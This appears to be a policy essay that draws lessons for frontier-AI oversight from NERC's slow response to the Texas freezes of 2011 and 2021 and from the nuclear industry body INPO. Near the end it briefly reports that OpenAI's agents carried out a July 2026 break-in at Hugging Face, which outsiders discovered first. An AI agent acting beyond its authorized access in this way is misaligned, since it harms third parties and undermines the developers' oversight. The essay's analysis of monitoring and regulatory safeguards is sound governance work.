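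Power plants are doing worse. Utility Dive reported that the forced outage rate, roughly the share of generating capacity unavailable because of breakdowns, reached 9.2% in 2025, after rarely exceeding 8% before. Coal plants and efficient gas plants caused most of the increase, and most large coal units are more than 40 years old.

This pattern fits the scope of the standards, which govern how companies run and maintain transmission lines but cannot make anyone replace an old power plant. The figures still don't prove that the standards caused the improvement. Companies were also replacing equipment and installing better sensors in these years, and the weather varied. The standards took effect across the country at once, so there is no similar group of unregulated American companies to compare with the regulated ones. NERC also compiles the figures that outsiders use to judge its performance.

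The absence of another blackout like that of 2003 is weak evidence too. Blackouts affecting at least 30 million people in the Northeast occurred in 1965 and 2003, 38 years apart. If such events happen independently at an average rate of one every 38 years, the chance of 19 quiet years is:

e^(−19/38) ≈ 61%

A run this long would therefore be more likely than not even if the standards had achieved nothing. Winter storms come more often, so they are a better test.

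### The Texas freezes of 2011 and 2021

Texas keeps its grid largely separate from its neighbours', which exempts it from most federal regulation of electricity markets. NERC's standards still apply there.

In early February 2011, Texas power plants began to freeze. The grid operator, ERCOT, had expected no trouble because it held 3,100 megawatts (MW) of reserves against a required 2,300. FERC and NERC's *Report on Outages and Curtailments During the Southwest Cold Weather Event* (2011) counted 193 generating units in ERCOT's area that failed or lost output within two days. At the worst point, about a third of the fleet was unavailable. ERCOT cut 4,000 MW of demand, which affected 3.2 million of the 4.4 million customers affected across the Southwest. The investigators thought Texas would very likely have suffered an uncontrolled blackout without that cut. Nearly half of the generators reserved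 for restarting the grid were also unavailable.

Weather directly caused 67% of the generator failures, measured by lost energy, and indirectly caused at least another 12%. A typical cause was a frozen sensing line, a thin tube that carries water pressure to an instrument. When the water freezes, the instrument gives a false reading and the plant may shut down.

Insulation and heating cables can prevent this. When the cold returned on February 10, Texans used more power than on any previous winter day, but ERCOT did not have to cut anyone off. Many plants had kept their emergency repairs and protective measures in place, which is some evidence that such measures work, though the second cold spell was also milder.

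The freeze also had precedents. The region had had six severe cold spells since 1983, and ERCOT had first ordered rolling blackouts in 1989. In August 2011 the investigators recommended winterization, which means protecting exposed equipment and checking it before each winter, but their recommendations were not binding.

NERC responded with guidelines and training and began work on a standard. In July 2013 a committee that set priorities for NERC's standards ranked extreme weather as a "low priority". It concluded that the effects of the 2011 freeze were isolated and that the guidelines were adequate. NERC dropped the project. *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* calls this perhaps one of NERC's most regrettable missteps.

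Cold weather disabled 19,500 MW of generation in January 2014 and 15,800 MW in January 2018. NERC restarted work on a standard only after the second event. As of 2019, a third of the plant owners and operators in one survey still had no winterization provisions.

The next freeze, in February 2021, nearly brought down the whole Texas grid. NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas*, a joint report with FERC, counted 1,045 generating units in Texas and nearby states that failed, lost output or could not start. In Texas, an average of 34,000 MW was unavailable for more than two days, nearly half of the state's record winter demand. Operators shed 23,418 MW across the region, most of it in Texas, in the largest controlled power cut in American history. The sudden loss of generation was more than four times as large as in 2011.

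Texas eventually counted 246 deaths. Most resulted from the loss of power, through causes such as hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning. More than 14 million people had to boil their water. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated the cost to the Texas economy at $80 billion to $130 billion.

FERC chairman Richard Glick said the 2011 recommendations "were not acted on", quoted in Community Impact's *Federal report finds more work is needed to prevent power outages* (2021). A binding standard would probably have reduced the disaster but not prevented it. The cold directly caused 53% of the lost generation in Texas, according to ERCOT figures cited in *Grid Reliability in the Electric Era*. Some of the rest was lost because plants ran short of gas, and Section 215 gives NERC no authority over gas wells.

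| Date | Event | Years since the 2011 freeze |
|---|---|---|
| February 2011 | Texas sheds 4,000 MW | 0 |
| August 2011 | FERC and NERC staff recommend winterization | 0.5 |
| July 2013 | A NERC committee ranks extreme weather as a low priority | 2.4 |
| January 2014 | Cold disables 19,500 MW | 2.9 |
| January 2018 | Cold disables 15,800 MW | 7.0 |
| July 2019 | FERC and NERC staff publish their review of the 2018 event | 8.4 |
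| February 2021 | Texas sheds 20,000 MW | 10.0 |
| June 2021 | NERC submits its first cold-weather standards | 10.4 |
| August 2021 | FERC approves them | 10.6 |
| December 2022 | Winter Storm Elliott | 11.9 |
| April 2023 | The first standards take effect | 12.2 |
| October 2024 | A duty to install freeze protection takes effect | 13.7 |

NERC took about two years after the July 2019 review to draft the first standards, FERC approved them in two months, and companies had 19 months to prepare. The other eight years passed before anyone resumed drafting, so a faster voting system would have saved little time.

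FERC shares the blame because it could have ordered NERC to write a cold-weather standard at any point after 2011. It used that power in 2013 for solar storms, which can damage transformers, and in 2014 for physical attacks on substations. FERC's own staff had co-written the 2011 recommendations, but the commission left cold weather to NERC's voluntary measures.

### Winters under the new standards

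Winter Storm Elliott struck the eastern United States in December 2022, after FERC had approved the first cold-weather standards but before they took effect. Energy Central reports 90,500 MW of unplanned outages. Utilities in the Southeast, including the Tennessee Valley Authority, had to disconnect customers. About 80% of the freezing failures occurred at temperatures within the plants' own documented limits. The first standards required owners to prepare cold-weather plans, but Elliott showed that a plant's documents could badly overstate how much cold its equipment could withstand.

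NERC's second set of standards went further and required physical protection, but the draft was lenient. It gave owners five years to protect existing plants, set no deadline for finishing corrective work, and let owners declare themselves exempt for technical, commercial or operational reasons. FERC approved the standards in February 2023 but ordered NERC to shorten the five-year period, add the missing deadline and write objective criteria for exemptions. Some owners wanted a guaranteed way to recover their costs first, but FERC refused to wait for one.

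The early results are mixed. NERC's *2025 Cold Weather Data Collection and Analysis Informational Filing* (2025) found that forced outages in the winter of 2024–2025 were consistent with historical performance. About 3% of winter capacity was under a plan to correct a weakness. A separate joint review of the January 2025 cold spells was more positive, and FERC credited grid operators and gas pipelines with learning from 2021.

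Winter Storm Fern brought long-lasting cold and ice to much of the country in January 2026. About a million people lost power when ice damaged local lines, but operators of the bulk power system did not have to shed load. NERC's chief executive attributed this partly to years of winterization but called the storm a near-miss (Robb 2026, *Testimony of James B. Robb*). The storm was less cold than forecast, and school and office closures reduced demand. Operators still declared two highest-level emergencies, and the Energy Department issued 20 emergency orders.

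A joint review published in September also credited the new standards, but FERC listed them alongside better preparation, earlier decisions to start up plants, and the emergency orders. Texas also has its own weatherization rules for power plants, and ERCOT planned at least 450 inspections that winter, according to its *Post-Event Report Winter Storm Fern* (2026). Power Magazine describes similar layers of federal, regional and state requirements elsewhere.

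Plants also continued to fail in large numbers. The energy consultant Goggin (2026) told Congress that at the storm's peak, a quarter of gas capacity was out of service in the Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid across much of the Great Plains. The standards have probably helped, but nobody has shown by how much. A better study would compare how often the same plants failed at the same temperatures before and after October 2024.

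### Three conditions for self-regulation

*Grid Reliability in the Electric Era*, by the law professors Joshua Macey, Shelley Welton and Hannah Wiseman, draws on research into many industries to explain when self-regulation works. The industry must have expertise that government lacks, and its members must have incentives to police one another. The industry's interests must also roughly match the public's, or an overseer must be strong enough to compensate for the mismatch.

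They think NERC comes closest to meeting the expertise condition. Utility engineers know how to run a grid, and FERC struggles to match industry salaries. The engineers know less about batteries, rooftop solar panels and other new equipment, and some of NERC's technical rules did not account for how solar plants behave.

Utilities had a strong incentive to police each other when a few monopolies owned everything. They shared wires, so one company's carelessness endangered the rest, and they could add the cost of precautions to customers' bills. Since the 1990s, independent generators have competed to sell power in much of the country. Spending on reliability raises a generator's costs and may reduce its sales. After a failure, each part of the industry can blame another, as gas companies, generators and officials did in Texas in 2021.

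On the public interest, Macey, Welton and Wiseman argue that NERC favours traditional power plants when the country needs a grid that runs mainly on renewable energy. Established utilities, which stand to lose business to newcomers, have at least three times the voting power of independent generators. FERC must give weight to NERC's judgment and cannot rewrite its standards. The article proposes more public members on NERC's board, new voting groups, an independent review committee and more power for FERC.

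The cold-weather record best supports the argument about incentives. Engineers already knew how to insulate pipes, so they did not lack expertise. The argument about the public interest depends more on politics. When the article appeared in 2024, federal law strongly supported renewable energy, but the Energy Department has since ordered coal plants to stay open. A standards body cannot easily align itself with a public goal that changes after an election.

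### The defence of NERC, and Moot's circuit breaker

*Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model*, published in the Energy Bar Association's journal in 2025, gives a more favourable assessment. Its writers, Jonathan First and Leigh Anne Faugust, are FERC lawyers who gave their personal views. They attribute the friction between FERC, NERC and the industry largely to Section 215, which gives each a role. NERC has produced comprehensive standards, and FERC has stepped in when NERC was slow. By 2016 NERC had dealt with 773 of FERC's instructions on standards and had 46 left. It has also retired about a hundred requirements that were redundant or did little for reliability.

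Most of these achievements, though real, reflect the regulators' work rather than the condition of the grid. After clearing most of the backlog, NERC and the industry argued for a "steady state" in which companies could get used to the existing rules. They argued for this in years when no standard covered cold weather. First and Faugust admit that the cold-weather rules developed thoroughly "if not efficiently", and they want better measures of whether enforcement improves reliability.

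In *A Modest Proposal for Reforms of the FERC's Reliability and Enforcement Programs* (2012), Moot, a former FERC general counsel who now represents energy companies, suggested ways to speed up the development and approval of standards. At the time, an average standard took 21.7 months to develop, and FERC's review could add up to two years. Moot wanted to keep the two-thirds vote, because a standard with broad support is easier to approve and less likely to end up in court. But if voters failed to settle an urgent matter in a reasonable time, a "circuit breaker" would let NERC's board propose a standard itself.

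He also wanted FERC's engineers to comment in writing on the most important drafts before NERC submitted them. FERC had criticized the clearances between trees and power lines in 2007, and NERC took nearly five years to submit a new formula. A government laboratory then found no evidence that the formula worked for trees. If FERC's engineers had commented early, the drafters might have learned that they lacked this evidence while they could still gather it.

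Both ideas are sensible, and in 2023 NERC gave its board a power much like the circuit breaker. The circuit breaker Moot proposed would not have helped with cold weather, however, because it was limited to matters that the board and a new steering committee considered top priorities. The committee ranked extreme weather as a low priority the following year. A circuit breaker for AI should therefore also respond to something the industry does not control, such as a second serious incident with the same cause.

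### Applying the conditions to frontier AI

Frontier developers have expertise that government lacks. That expertise would help them write rules on access to model weights or sandbox design, but it would help less with a rule on whether a model is safe to release, because developers don't yet know how to measure that either.

Frontier AI developers have weaker incentives to prevent failures than the old monopoly utilities had, because a developer that delays a model for extra tests may lose sales to a rival that doesn't. They also share no physical network through which one company's error would immediately disrupt all the others, although they may share suppliers.

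The independent Texas generator is a closer comparison. Its owner pays for insulation every year but benefits only in a rare freeze. During the 2011 freeze, the price of electricity reached $3,000 per megawatt-hour, so a 500-MW plant that kept running could earn $1.5 million an hour. Yet hundreds of units were unprepared for both that freeze and the next one. Companies seem to discount large but infrequent losses, and an AI catastrophe would be harder to predict than winter weather.

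Developers and the public both want to avoid a catastrophe, but people who never used the product may bear most of the damage, as Texans did in 2021 when they lost running water. A developer will not count all of that harm when it decides how much testing to do.

### The nuclear operators' example

Supporters of self-regulation can reply that one developer's disaster would bring harsh rules for every developer, so each has a reason to watch the others. American nuclear operators reasoned this way after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, and they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) by the end of that year. In his book on the institute, the political scientist Joseph Rees called the companies "hostages of each other," a phrase that Macey, Welton and Wiseman also apply to the old electric utilities.

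INPO sends teams, which include staff from other companies, to inspect each plant about every two years. It gives each plant a grade, which is confidential but shared among the heads of the nuclear companies. The industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums. A poor grade therefore costs a company money and embarrasses its chief executive in front of his peers.

American reactors produced less than 60% of their potential output in 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s. INPO probably contributed to this improvement, but the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission had also tightened its rules, and operators had gained experience.

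Peer pressure worked best when a regulator backed it. INPO criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting its owner to fix the problems. In 1987 the commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its complaints to the owner's board, and the top executives left. But INPO and the commission could still both miss a serious danger. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The plant belonged to FirstEnergy, which also owned the lines that set off the 2003 blackout.

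A simple calculation shows what shared risk can and cannot do. Suppose an AI disaster would cost five developers $100 billion in lost business, divided equally, and that one of them faces the earlier choice of skipping tests to release a model a week early for an extra $50 million. Doing so would raise the chance of disaster by one in a thousand:

Its own expected loss: $20 billion × 0.001 = $20 million
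The other four's expected loss: $80 billion × 0.001 = $80 million

The developer comes out $30 million ahead by skipping the tests, so fear of a disaster does not stop it. Its rivals have good reason to want it stopped, so an industry body might be worth having. But that body would need to find out about the skipped tests and impose a penalty of more than $30 million. The calculation also leaves out harm to people outside the industry.

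The events of July 2026 suggest that AI developers are, to some extent, held responsible for each other's failures. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched its own records, and members of Congress proposed a shutdown law that would cover every large developer. But nuclear companies in 1979 mostly did not compete for the same customers, so they could share their mistakes without helping a rival. They also needed a federal licence to operate, and no company could start running a reactor without joining the group at risk. A foreign AI developer, or one that releases open weights, could cause a disaster without belonging to an American industry body.

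INPO is therefore a good model for peer inspection and for sharing lessons among developers. It does not show that an industry can do without a government regulator, because INPO has always operated alongside one.

### Standards and model releases

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and was preparing GPT-5.6 less than a year later. If an AI standards body had begun work on a standard the day GPT-5 was released and taken 21.7 months, NERC's average in 2010, it would finish in about June 2027. Government review and time for companies to prepare would add to that. If the delay matched the 12.2 years between the 2011 freeze and the first enforceable cold-weather standard, a danger revealed by ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would have no binding rule until early 2035.

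In AI, delay can also leave a standard addressing the wrong problem. Cold weather threatened the grid in the same way in 2021 as in 2011, so the late grid standard still addressed the right problem, even though people had died in the meantime. A late AI test may measure an ability that every new model has, or miss a danger that did not exist when drafting began.

Some AI rules would last longer. For example, however capable its models are, a developer will need to know who can copy their weights. A standards body could write such rules at roughly NERC's pace and use a faster process only for the list of required tests. But a faster process achieves nothing if nobody has to start it, so the law should give the regulator a fixed time after each serious incident, perhaps 90 days, to propose a rule or publish its reasons for not doing so.

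### Signs that an AI regime is failing

Catastrophes should be too rare to show whether an AI regime works, so an observer would have to watch for earlier signs. Most of the signs in the table appeared on the power grid before or after a disaster.

| Sign | What to count | Example from the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Lessons stay voluntary | Months since each incident review without a binding rule or a published refusal | The 2011 recommendations |
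| The same cause returns | Incidents with a cause that an earlier review identified | Frozen equipment in 2011, 2018, 2021 and 2022 |
| Companies excuse themselves | Exemptions that no outsider has checked | NERC's draft on freeze protection |
| Safety documents prove wrong | Incidents involving models or systems that had passed their tests | Plants that froze above their documented limits in 2022 |
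| Emergency powers fill the gaps | Emergency orders per year | The 20 orders during Winter Storm Fern |
| Rules fall behind the technology | Required tests that every new model passes easily | Technical rules that did not suit solar plants |
| The regulator grades itself | Key figures that outside researchers cannot check | NERC's yearly reviews |

The number of reported incidents is hard to interpret, because it also rises when developers search their records more carefully. A fall to zero would be suspicious while developers were giving agents more work and access. Recording who discovered each incident would be more useful. Power companies find most of their violations themselves, whereas Hugging Face announced the July break-in before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. If victims and journalists keep finding incidents before developers do, the developers' monitoring is failing,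 even if they pass their audits.

One bad figure could have an innocent explanation. For example, a recommendation may turn out to be mistaken, or a new regulator may need emergency orders while it writes its first rules. Repeated incidents with the same cause are harder to excuse, especially when the industry body has already considered the problem and called it minor. Congress could decide in advance that if a second serious incident has the same cause as the first and still no rule covers it, the right to draft that rule passes from the industry body to the government agency.
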